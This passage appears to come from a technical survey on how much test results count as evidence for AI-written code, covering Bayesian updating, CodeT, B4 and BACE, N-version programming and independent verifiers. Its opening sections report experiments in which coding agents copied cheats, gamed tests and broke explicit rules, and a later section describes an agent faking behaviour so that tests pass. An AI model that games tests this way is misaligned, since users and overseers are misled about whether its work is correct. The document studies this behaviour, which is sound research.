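The effect is still very large. An accepted cheat might influence an agent both by showing it how to pass an otherwise impossible test and by suggesting that the team allows cheating. Vaid separated these two influences by keeping the code the same and changing only the label. The share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when they read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. So the apparent permission matters, but most agents copied the cheat even when told it had been punished.

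Cheating can spread even when a reviewer rejects it, which is a problem for teams that rely on reviewers. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted in the record.

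Cheating sometimes carried over to other work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't, even though the record for the new problem was empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, no code was labelled "accepted". Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

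Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. It still had a 4.1% gaming rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Shortcut, ambiguity or incompetence?

Gui's explanation, that models learned the shortcut from leaky training environments, fits both the DeepSeek model's remark about how benchmarks store their projects and the large differences between models with the same instructions and tools. Zhao and colleagues cite more direct evidence from another benchmark, on which additional reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. But looking for an existing fix can also be sensible programming rather than a trick learned from leaky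 training, since anyone working on an old copy of Linux should check whether somebody has already fixed the bug.

Unclear instructions therefore account for part of the measured gaming. They are a good explanation for agents that open an unguarded folder, or that face contradictory tests without being told which requirement comes first. Most rates also fell steeply after a specific instruction, which suggests that many agents will follow a rule once they know it applies.

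Agents also broke explicit rules, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 gamed more than half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions. Vaid's agents had a written ban and permission to stop, but the acceptance labels rewarded breaking the ban. Many agents followed the labels, as one would expect from models trained to pass tests.

Incompetence best explains most of SpecBench's gap, where agents built parts that didn't fit together, but it doesn't explain the missing libraries in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Incompetence can also lead to gaming, since a shortcut mostly helps an agent that can't solve the task. Better models should therefore game less on today's tasks, but people will also give them harder ones.

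## How much should a pass or a fail count as evidence?

Missing test cases, flaky tests and gaming weaken a test result by different amounts. If the agent has estimates of the two error rates, p and q, it can calculate how much weight a result deserves using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

### Updating the odds

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that the code is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3. A test result multiplies the odds by a factor:

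- after a pass: odds × (1 − q) ÷ p
- after a fail: odds × q ÷ (1 − p)

Each factor compares how often correct and wrong code produce that result. If half of 200 versions of the shop's shipping function are correct, tests with p = 0.30 and q = 0.05 pass 95 of the correct versions and 30 of the wrong ones. A version that passes therefore has a 95 in 125 chance of being correct, or 76%. The tests fail 5 correct versions and 70 wrong ones, so a version that fails has a 5 in 75 chance of being correct, or about 7%. The formula gives the same answers, with factors of 3.17 for a pass and 0.07 for a fail.

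The starting odds matter as much as the tests do.

| Chance of correct code before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 76% | 7% |
| 90% | 97% | 39% |

In the top row, most passes are false because the builder, like GenProg, is usually wrong. In the bottom row, 39% of the failures are false alarms.

In this example a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass, because it divides the odds by 14, while a pass multiplies them by about 3. A fail is stronger whenever p(1 − p) is larger than q(1 − q), that is, when p is closer to 50% than q is. With the rough estimates for strong agents on SWE-bench Verified (p about 44%, q about 12%), a pass doubles the odds and a fail divides them by nearly five.

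### What each kind of failure does to the odds

The next table starts from even odds in every row and changes one thing about the tests.

| What went wrong | Correct code passes | Wrong code passes | Chance correct after a pass | Chance correct after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| The suite misses more cases | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Some tests are too strict | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
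| A fifth of runs fail by chance | 76% | 24% | 76% | 24% |
| The builder revised until it passed | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| The test runner always reports a pass | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |

The flaky suite in the fourth row fails by chance equally often on correct and wrong code, so a pass is as strong evidence as it would be without the flakiness, and only a fail is weaker evidence. This no longer holds if the agent reruns the suite until it passes.

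The fifth row shows why a pass at the end of a long session can be weak evidence. Suppose a builder always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, and each wrong program has a 30% chance of passing. If the builder gets one attempt per task, code that passes has a 76% chance of being correct. If it gets seven, the chance that at least one wrong program passes on a task it can't solve is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. Nearly every task then ends in a pass, and almost half of the passes are false. A builder that games the tests can reach the same p much faster.

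Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when tests sometimes pass wrong programs, retrying until a program passes can raise accuracy only up to a point, however much computing power is used. This is because retrying doesn't make a wrong program less likely to pass. In their experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because after that the harm from false passes outweighed the benefit of extra solutions. They conclude that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong model's first-attempt accuracy by retrying.

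An agent that reads its test failures does more than sample new programs, since its revisions may repair the code. If they do, the repairs make the code more likely to be correct, but the final pass still adds little evidence. A test that played no part in the revisions is more informative.

In the last row, correct and wrong code produce the same result, so the factor is 1 and the agent learns nothing. Even a suspicion that this is happening limits how much evidence passes can provide. If there is a 10% chance that the runner always reports a pass, wrong code will pass any number of suites at least 10% of the time, so no amount of testing through that runner can multiply the odds by more than 10. Starting from even odds, passes can raise the probability that the code is correct to at most 91%.

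Faults that the tests can't detect create a similar ceiling. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves that if some wrong programs pass every available test, the probability of correctness can't exceed the share of correct programs among all those that pass. Suppose 60% of the programs an agent might write are correct, 5% charge the right fee but expose customers' addresses, and the rest charge the wrong fee. Once tests have eliminated the programs with the wrong fee, the chance that the code is correct is 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or 92%, and more tests of the fee can't raise it.

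### Tests that share a mistake

If a program passes two suites whose errors are independent, the factors multiply. Two passes with a factor of 3.17 each give odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%. Ten passes would give odds of about 100,000 to 1, but that is far too high if one agent wrote all ten suites from the same reading of the task, because their errors aren't independent. If that reading is wrong, as in the voucher example, all ten can pass wrong code.

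For the second suite, p is therefore the chance that it passes wrong code *that the first suite has already passed*. If that chance is 90%, the second pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, and the probability that the code is correct rises from 76% to 77%, not 91%.

Code and tests are often not independent when a model writes both. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that models often repeated the faults of generated code in the tests they wrote after it. Those tests had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, well below the rate for tests written independently of the code.

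Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such dependence, which *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) applies to tests. If n tests have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 tests are worth 1.9 and 1,000 tests are worth 2.0. The formula describes how much the number of detections varies, so it isn't an exact exponent for Bayes' rule, but it does show how little sheer quantity can add.

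The same caution applies to an oracle that returns a probability instead of a verdict. Barr and colleagues note that sampling such an oracle repeatedly can give any desired confidence, as long as it does clearly better than a coin toss. When a model acts as the oracle, repeated sampling helps with errors that vary from one sample to the next, but it can't correct a misreading that recurs in every sample.

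Using different models may reduce the dependence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs from several models and found that their failures were less correlated among stronger models. The tasks were self-contained competition problems with one correct behaviour, which the paper calls a best case for independence. However, Egashira and colleagues collected test suites from different models for whole command-line programs, and those suites missed many of the same faults.

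### When the tests may be wrong too

For tests that an agent writes itself, q is often large, and a pass can mean that the code and the test are both wrong. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, work out when a pass is still good news. Let a be the chance that the test's expected value is right, and c the chance that the test reaches the faulty part of a wrong program. In their model, correct code passes only if the expected value is right, so 1 − q = a. Wrong code fails only if the test reaches the fault and the expected value is right, so p = 1 − ac. A pass raises the odds when 1 − q is larger than p, which rearranges to

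a > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If tests reach the fault half the time and fewer than two thirds of them have the right expected value, a pass is evidence against the code.

The model understates how much a pass counts as evidence when it assumes that a test with a wrong expected value always passes wrong code. That happened in the voucher example, but many wrong tests would fail any program. The model also overstates the evidence, because Shi and colleagues estimate c from branch coverage, the share of the code's alternative paths that the tests run, and get about 96%. The tests at 20 and 80 euros ran both branches of `shipping_fee` and still missed the fault at 50.

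Other methods start with many programs and many tests, all of uncertain quality, and look for agreement among them. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had a model write 100 programs for each problem, along with a large set of tests. It grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests, then scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they passed. In the paper's example, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, beating a lone program that passes four tests and scores 4. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the method raised a Codex model's accuracy from 47.0% to 65.8%.

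CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples, and that wrong programs are wrong in different ways and so rarely agree. A common misreading of the task breaks both assumptions. If 60 of the 100 programs and most of the tests share the misreading, they form the largest group, and CodeT picks its answer from that group.

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) replaces CodeT's score with a probability. In its example, five tests check four programs meant to add two numbers, and the last two tests expect wrong values.

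| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| C | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| D | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

A and B are correct, but a simple count of passes would choose C. B4 assumes in turn that each group is correct. If A and B are correct, the tests they pass are right, the tests they fail are wrong, and C and D are wrong programs. Wrong programs then passed right tests in 3 of 6 cases and wrong tests in 3 of 4. B4 calculates how probable those counts are, averaging over the possible values of the unknown error rates, and adds a preference for larger groups. A and B score 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the score for C (1.15 × 10⁻¹³) and a thousand times the score for D.

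The paper also explains when the simpler rules fail. Counting passes works if there are many correct tests, but with enough wrong programs, one will pass as many tests as a correct program does. CodeT improves with more programs if correct ones are common enough, and otherwise gets worse. On problems where fewer than half the programs were correct, B4's accuracy was 10–12% higher than CodeT's in relative terms. On the hardest set, B4 chose a correct program 24% of the time, compared with 16% for CodeT.

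B4's weak point is its assumption that a wrong program will seldom pass a wrong test, which would require the program to make the same mistake as the test by accident. Chen and colleagues measured rates close to zero on HumanEval with five older models, but they acknowledge that misreading the problem could raise the rate.

### BACE's noisy sensors

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) treats each test run as a reading from an unreliable sensor. It keeps a population of programs and a population of tests, and gives every program and test a probability of being right. The chance that a program passes a test depends on whether the program is right and whether the test is right. A language model revises both populations over ten rounds.

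| Program | Test | Chance of a pass | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 100% | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 10% | α |
| Wrong | Right | 20% | β |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25% | γ |

If b is the current probability that the test is right, a result changes the odds that the program is correct as follows:

- after a pass: odds × (b + α(1 − b)) ÷ (βb + γ(1 − b))
- after a fail: odds × (1 − α)(1 − b) ÷ ((1 − β)b + (1 − γ)(1 − b))

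These are the two factors from Bayes' rule again, with 1 − q and p now averaged over the possibility that the test is wrong. BACE gives each test in its starting population a probability of 20%. A pass on such a test multiplies the program's odds by only 1.17, and a fail multiplies them by 0.95. Once the test's probability has risen to 90%, the factors are 4.4 and 0.11. (BACE can also scale every update down, so that early results don't dominate.)

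The tests gain or lose credibility through the same formulas with α and β exchanged. Usually a test gains when a program passes it, but this reverses if the program is almost certainly wrong. For a program with probability b of being correct, a pass helps the test only if

b(1 − α − β + γ) > γ − β

With BACE's rates, the bracket is 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.95 and the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, so the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. A program with a 2% chance of being correct passes a right test with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.216 and a wrong test with probability 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.247. A pass is therefore more likely if the test is wrong, and it lowers the odds that the test is right by about 13%. Exchanging α and β gives the threshold for judging programs, which is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%. If a test's chance of being right is below that, passing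 it counts against the program.

The threshold for tests exists only because Silva and Perera set γ higher than β, which assumes that wrong programs pass wrong tests more easily than they pass correct tests. B4 assumes the opposite. Neither assumption rests on measurements of current agents, and Silva and Perera chose their values by trying several and checking whether the search settled down. Which assumption is correct depends on how often the code and the tests share a misreading, and an agent can't observe that from the results.

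BACE partly avoids this problem by using the one to three worked examples that come with each coding task. It assumes these examples are correct and never revises that assumption. Passing an example multiplies a program's odds of being correct by 5, and failing one reduces them to zero. BACE then judges the generated tests mostly by the programs that passed the examples.

On 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, BACE beat CodeSIM, a system that plans and simulates code without generating tests, by 2.5 percentage points with GPT-5-Mini, 5.0 with GPT-OSS-120b and 5.4 with Qwen2.5-Coder-7b. These gains are only two to four problems, and with GPT-5-Mini the results varied between runs by more than the gain. The evidence against the opposite approach, treating generated tests as the truth, is stronger. AgentCoder, which takes that approach, solved 52.1% of problems with GPT-OSS-120b, while the model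 solved 57.5% without any tests.

Silva and Perera also tested BACE on the 37 hardest problems, adding its parts one at a time. The model alone solved 26.1%. Evolving the programs with only the anchors as tests raised this to 41.4%. Adding a fixed set of generated tests raised it to 44.1%, and evolving the tests as well raised it to 49.6%. Most of the improvement came from the anchors and the repeated revision. No version evolved the tests without the Bayesian weights, so the contribution of the weights is unknown.

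### Limits that better calculation can't remove

Two papers from 2026 examine how much can be gained by using the same test results in more sophisticated ways. One of them, *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026), compares strict scoring, which gives a program credit only for passing a whole suite, with soft scoring, which counts the share of tests passed. Menet and colleagues prove that soft measures of how similarly two programs behave are far less noisy than strict ones. On a set of quantum-programming problems with GPT-OSS-120B, choosing at random gave 42.0% correct programs, strict scoring 48.5% and soft scoring 54.1%. Soft scoring also beat B4, even though it amounts to counting passes, which had done poorly in B4's experiments with older models. Newer models may write enough correct tests for counting to work.

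Menet and colleagues' second result concerns an agent that revises its code after each test run. The agent can learn how a library behaves by running code, but not what the user meant by an ambiguous request. They call the loss from this ambiguity "irreducible regret", which no amount of test feedback removes. They estimate it by comparing the final accuracy of an agent that uses its own tests with that of an agent that gets feedback from the official tests.

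| Benchmark | Estimated loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard (tasks using many libraries) | 30.7 |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim (quantum programming) | 16.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5.3 |
| LeetCodeDataset (puzzles with worked examples) | about 0 |

The estimates probably reflect more than ambiguity. Official tests can demand things that the task never mentioned, and an agent's own tests can be poor even when the task is clear. With their own tests, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 barely improved over ten rounds. Still, making the quantum tasks clearer by adding a description of the official tests, including examples, more than doubled the improvement from revising, from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

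*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, November 2026) tested whether a more exact version of B4's calculation would choose better programs. B4 assumes that the programs in a group are either all correct or all wrong. The exact version gives each program its own probability of being correct, so a group can contain both correct and wrong programs. With B4's standard settings, the exact version changed none of 2,421 selections on the data used to develop the analysis and none of 4,035 on a separate archive. Across 80 settings, it changed 85 of 107,600 selections in that archive. Four of those changes improved the expected result, five made it worse and the other 76 did not affect it.

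Part of the reason is that the pass/fail table may not show which programs are correct. Cai describes two cases. In the first, both tests are right, and most programs pass both because they are correct. In the second, both tests are wrong, the few correct programs fail both, and most programs pass because they share the tests' mistake. The two tables look the same, so a method using only the table that usually chooses correctly in one case must usually choose wrongly in the other. B4's settings give the second case a very low probability, but an agent that has misread its task is in that case, and it can find this out only from something outside the table, such as the specification or a trusted example.

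### When the assumptions fail

B4 makes no allowance for flaky tests, because it assumes that correct programs pass exactly the same tests. If one of two correct programs fails a test by chance, B4 puts them in different groups and treats it as impossible that both are correct. In Cai's archive, 156 of 1,345 sets of results had programs that passed all the available held-out tests but differed on the generated ones. Flakiness could be the cause, but so could weak held-out tests. BACE's rule for anchors has the same weakness, because a single chance failure permanently removes a correct program. If the rule allowed correct code a 1% chance of failing, a failed anchor would instead divide the program's odds of being correct by 80, and later evidence could restore them.

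B4 also assumes that at least one program in the set is correct. In 774 of Cai's 1,345 sets (58%), no program passed the held-out tests. A selection rule still returns the best-scoring program from such a set, but the score shows only that it beat the others. An agent should assign a starting probability to "none of these is correct", based on how hard the task is.

Not knowing p, the probability that wrong code passes a suite, matters little for one result but more for several. Suppose a suite's p could equally well be 10% or 50%. The average is 30%, so after one pass the code is still 76% likely to be correct. If a second suite by the same writer has the same unknown p, wrong code passes both with probability (0.1² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 13%, not 0.3² = 9%. After two passes, the code is then 87% likely to be correct instead of 91%. When a test writer's quality is uncertain, the results of all that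 writer's tests are dependent, even if the individual errors are random.

A measured p is an average over the mistakes a builder happens to make, so it applies only when there is no adversary. An attacker can choose a fault that the tests don't check, and for that fault p is close to 100%. In the experiment by Trad and colleagues, a pass multiplied the odds that a GPT-5-Mini patch was free of the planted weakness by 0.60 ÷ 0.64, slightly less than 1. When a task comes from a stranger, an agent shouldn't count passes on ordinary tests as evidence of security.

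### When a test and the specification disagree

An agent's function charges nothing for shipping an order of exactly 50 euros, and a test expects a fee of 5. The agent was 80% sure of its code before the run. How far the failure should shake that confidence depends on how credible the test was. With BACE's error rates, the figures are:

| Chance that the test was right, before the run | Chance that the code is correct, after the failure | Chance that the test is wrong, after the failure |
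|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% | 38% |
| 60% | 65% | 78% |

A test that maintainers have relied on for years might belong in the top row, and one the agent wrote ten minutes earlier in the bottom row. A failure in the older test is a good reason to change the code, while the same failure in the new one is a good reason to examine the test.

The agent can then get new evidence by rereading the specification. The rule that orders of 50 euros or more ship free contradicts the test. If an agent finds such a contradiction ten times as often for wrong tests as for right ones, the middle row changes to a 71% chance that the code is correct and an 86% chance that the test is wrong. The factor of ten is reasonable only if the agent reads the rule correctly, and an agent that misread it once may misread it again.

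Egashira and colleagues had a model find out why generated tests failed on correct programs. To blame a test, the model had to quote the sentence in the specification that was misinterpreted in the test, and the verdict was invalid if the quotation wasn't word for word. If no sentence covered the behaviour, the model had to blame the specification for being incomplete. If a test depended on a fixed wait, other tests in its file were flaky and the specification allowed delays, the model treated the failure as a flaw in the test unless it recurred on replay. A coding agent could follow the same steps and show the quoted sentence to the user, who can check it in seconds.

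Without such a check, an agent may build a test's mistakes into the product. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a test that typed into a web page before the page was ready, so the text disappeared. No real user would type that fast, but the agent bypassed the page's normal way of handling input to make the test pass. Another test checked only that three phrases appeared on the screen. The original was a working application, but the agent built a page that only displayed those phrases.

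The agent in *TDD-Agent* (2026) looks for the cause of a failure and may then revise either the code or the tests. After a pass, it considers adding stronger tests. This approach makes sense when tests are often wrong, but the agent needs a reason to change a test other than the failure itself. If it replaces the expected value with whatever the code returned, the next run will pass whether the code is right or wrong, so the factor will be 1.

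If the quoted sentence supports the test, the agent should fix the code. If it contradicts the test, the agent should leave the code unchanged and report the conflict, even though the test suite still fails. By BACE's rates, correct code passes a wrong test 10% of the time and wrong code 25% of the time. Passing a test known to be wrong therefore multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 0.4, and failing it multiplies them by 1.2.

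When the specification doesn't cover the case, neither a pass nor a fail shows what the user wants. Menet and colleagues suggest detecting this by comparing the programs from an agent's last few rounds of revision. If these still behave differently after the agent has learned all it can from running code, the specification is probably ambiguous. On two benchmarks, this method gave estimates of 27% and 12%, fairly close to the 31% and 16% they obtained using the official tests. If the estimate exceeded a chosen level, the agent would stop testing and ask the user. In the shop's case, it might ask whether a refund, entered as an order of −10 euros, should carry a shipping fee.

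## Does a separate verifier catch what the builder's tests miss?

Ten test suites that one agent writes from the same reading of a task provide little more evidence than one. A separate verifier can add more, but only if it catches faults the builder missed, which depends on how independent it is of the builder.

### Four kinds of independence

A verifier has a separate context if it hasn't read the builder's conversation, reasoning, code or tests. For the shop's voucher rule, it would see only the sentence about customers who pay 50 euros or more for the goods, and it might read that sentence correctly where the builder did not. A new session with the same model is enough to provide a separate context. A different model is more independent, because two sessions of one model share the same training data and habits.

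The other two kinds of separation are authority and incentives. A verifier has separate authority if the builder can't start, configure or stop it, or edit its tests. It has separate incentives if it gains nothing from the builder's success. A model rewarded whenever the checks pass has an incentive to write easy tests.

Makers of safety-critical software already use separate verifiers. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, an introduction to independent verification and validation, uses a three-part definition from the engineering body IEEE: technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA's *SWE-141* requires such checks for certain categories of project. A report from the National Academies warns that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce independent verification just when a project needs more of it. Sion and April adapt the three parts to coding agents by splitting technical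 independence into context and model, and replacing financial independence with incentives.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only one input in a million.

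*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, thousands of kilometres apart, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

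Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blame a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. A tester with the same gap in knowledge would probably not have tested 180 degrees either.

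### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result. They said that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming, and that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found few shared faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with rules that isolate the teams, control their communication and require their programs to differ.

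In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that the Los Angeles group counted identical faults but never tested statistically whether programs failed on the same inputs. Faults that look unrelated in the code can still cause failures on the same input. The group's 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A separate study led by NASA, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, had also found dependent failures.

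The reply is persuasive about independence, but it doesn't show that separate versions are useless, and Knight and Leveson never said they were. On average, one of their programs failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a majority of three failed on about 40, where independent failures would have given about 1. Separate authors therefore helped a great deal, but far less than they would have if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

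### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

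Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, often across different agents and languages. The usual cause was a condition about the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that programs shared.

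*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* measured how much of this overlap comes from using the same model. Across 224 problems, a vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A fresh session may therefore avoid a misreading that arose in the builder's conversation, but it won't prevent mistakes that the model is prone to in every session.

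### Tests before the code, then tests of the code

In Sion and April's proposal for coding agents, the builder writes the program, the verifier produces evidence about it, and a person decides whether to release it. Before the builder starts, the person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists what must be demonstrated for each requirement. For a document storage service, one entry might be that no user's request ever returns another user's document.

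The verifier works in two phases. In Phase A it writes tests from the specification, the contract and the program's public interface (the list of functions and their inputs), without seeing the code. Faults in the code therefore can't shape these tests, though the verifier can still misread the specification. In Phase B it reads the code and adds tests aimed at how the program works, but it can't change the Phase A tests.

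Mutation testing is one of three techniques that Phase B relies on. A tool can plant the small faults automatically. Suppose the shop's function now correctly checks `total >= 50`. The tool changes this to `total > 50` and runs the tests at 20 and 80 euros. Both pass, so the altered program, called a mutant, has survived. The verifier then needs to add a test at exactly 50, taking the expected fee from the specification rather than the code.

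Some mutants survive because they behave the same as the original code. If every order is a whole number of euros, `total > 49` is equivalent to `total >= 50`, so no test can pass on one and fail on the other. A score below 100% is therefore normal. The carefully refined suites in the study of 224 problems caught 86% of their mutants.

In property-based testing, the verifier writes a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool tries hundreds of generated inputs. The choice of rule matters more than the number of inputs. The rule "the fee never rises as the order grows" is true of the shop's original, faulty function, so testing it on a million orders would not find the fault. The rule "the fee is 0 when the total is at least 50, and 5 otherwise" fails as soon as the tool tries 50.

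Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random, altered or malformed inputs. A common version keeps any input that makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, then alters it. Fuzzing usually detects only crashes and other obvious failures, so it might reveal that the shipping function stops with an error when the total is text, but not that it charges the wrong fee for a total of 50.

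When a test fails, the verifier gives the builder a counterexample: the input, what the program did and which requirement it broke. It withholds the test so the builder can't write code just to pass it. It also doesn't suggest a repair, because a verifier that fixes code becomes a second builder and is no longer independent of the code it checks.

### A study with 46 planted faults

Sion and April tested part of this proposal, leaving out the contracts and the human decision. They registered their two main hypotheses, the models and the budgets before the main runs. The programs were three small web-style services in Python, each with ten written requirements. Sion and April wrote one for documents and payments, Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote one for room booking, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote one for equipment loans. Sion and April dropped a fourth service, written by Gemini 3, because it never passed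 the preparatory checks.

The researchers planted 46 faults across the three services. Each fault was a single local change to a correct program, and the changed program still passed a small set of visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and tests from the specification and the visible tests, with up to five rounds of revision. Verifiers in a fresh context then wrote further tests. The researchers did this five times per service and counted how many planted faults each set of tests caught.

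| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, Phase A only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, Phase B only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The first hypothesis was that a fresh-context verifier using both phases would catch more faults than the builder's tests. The verifier did better on 11 of the 46 faults, the builder's tests did better on 1, and they tied on 34. A difference this lopsided would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. On the two services that other models wrote, the verifier did better on seven faults, all in the booking service, and the builder's tests did better on none. On the loans service, the builder's tests and every verifier using the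 same model caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

Two faults that the builder's tests missed show what the verifier added. In the documents service, each payment request carries a key so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The key must belong to the user, so that it still works if the user logs in again. One planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, and another did the same to the markers that track a user's place in a long list. The builder's program handled the keys and markers correctly in every run, but its tests never checked for either fault. The tests missed these faults in all ten chances, and the two-phase verifier caught them in six of the ten.

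The builder's suite did well on another measure, catching about 95% of automatically generated mutants. A high mutation score evidently doesn't guarantee that tests cover the subtle interactions in a specification.

Some of the improvement may come from more testing rather than from the verifier's independence. The verifiers used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens (chunks of text that models process) per run, and in Phase B they saw up to six surviving mutants. No condition gave the builder the same token budget and the same mutants in its original session.

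The second hypothesis was that a verifier from another provider would catch a different number of faults. GPT-5.5 caught fewer than Claude. Claude did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 on none, and they tied on 33. This is a poor test of whether using a different model helps, because it compared only one pair of models, which may differ in skill. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens as Claude in the same two phases.

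The results are less clear about which phase mattered more. Sion and April credit Phase A with most of the detection because, in the two-phase runs, 27 fault-and-run combinations were caught only by Phase A and 7 only by Phase B. But the Phase B verifier could read the earlier tests and had no reason to repeat them. When each phase ran by itself, Phase B caught slightly more. Starting from the specification more clearly helped the verifier notice ambiguities. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. Phase A raised one of them, whether an empty payment key is valid, in 3 of 5 runs on its own and in all 5 when Phase B followed. The builder and the Phase B verifier never mentioned it.

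### Correct programs blocked

In the main study, all 15 of the builder's final programs passed every visible and hidden test, so the verifier had no faulty program to catch. The study shows that the verifier wrote more sensitive tests, but not that it would have stopped a real mistake by this builder. It can measure only the downside of using those tests to decide what to release.

The verifiers blocked many correct programs when a single failing test was enough to block a release. The two-phase Claude verifier blocked 14 of the 15, the Phase A verifier blocked 13, the Phase B verifier blocked 11 and GPT-5.5 blocked 4. The builder's own tests blocked none.

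Most of these blocks came from a defect in the harness, the program that ran the tests. It called every test without arguments, so any test that the verifier had written to run with several values crashed, even on the correct reference program. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers first counted as invalid. In one run, the builder worked this out, replied that the verifier's tests had crashed because they received no arguments, and left its code unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates two questions that the harness had merged: whether the verifier ran properly on the right program, and whether its judgment was good.

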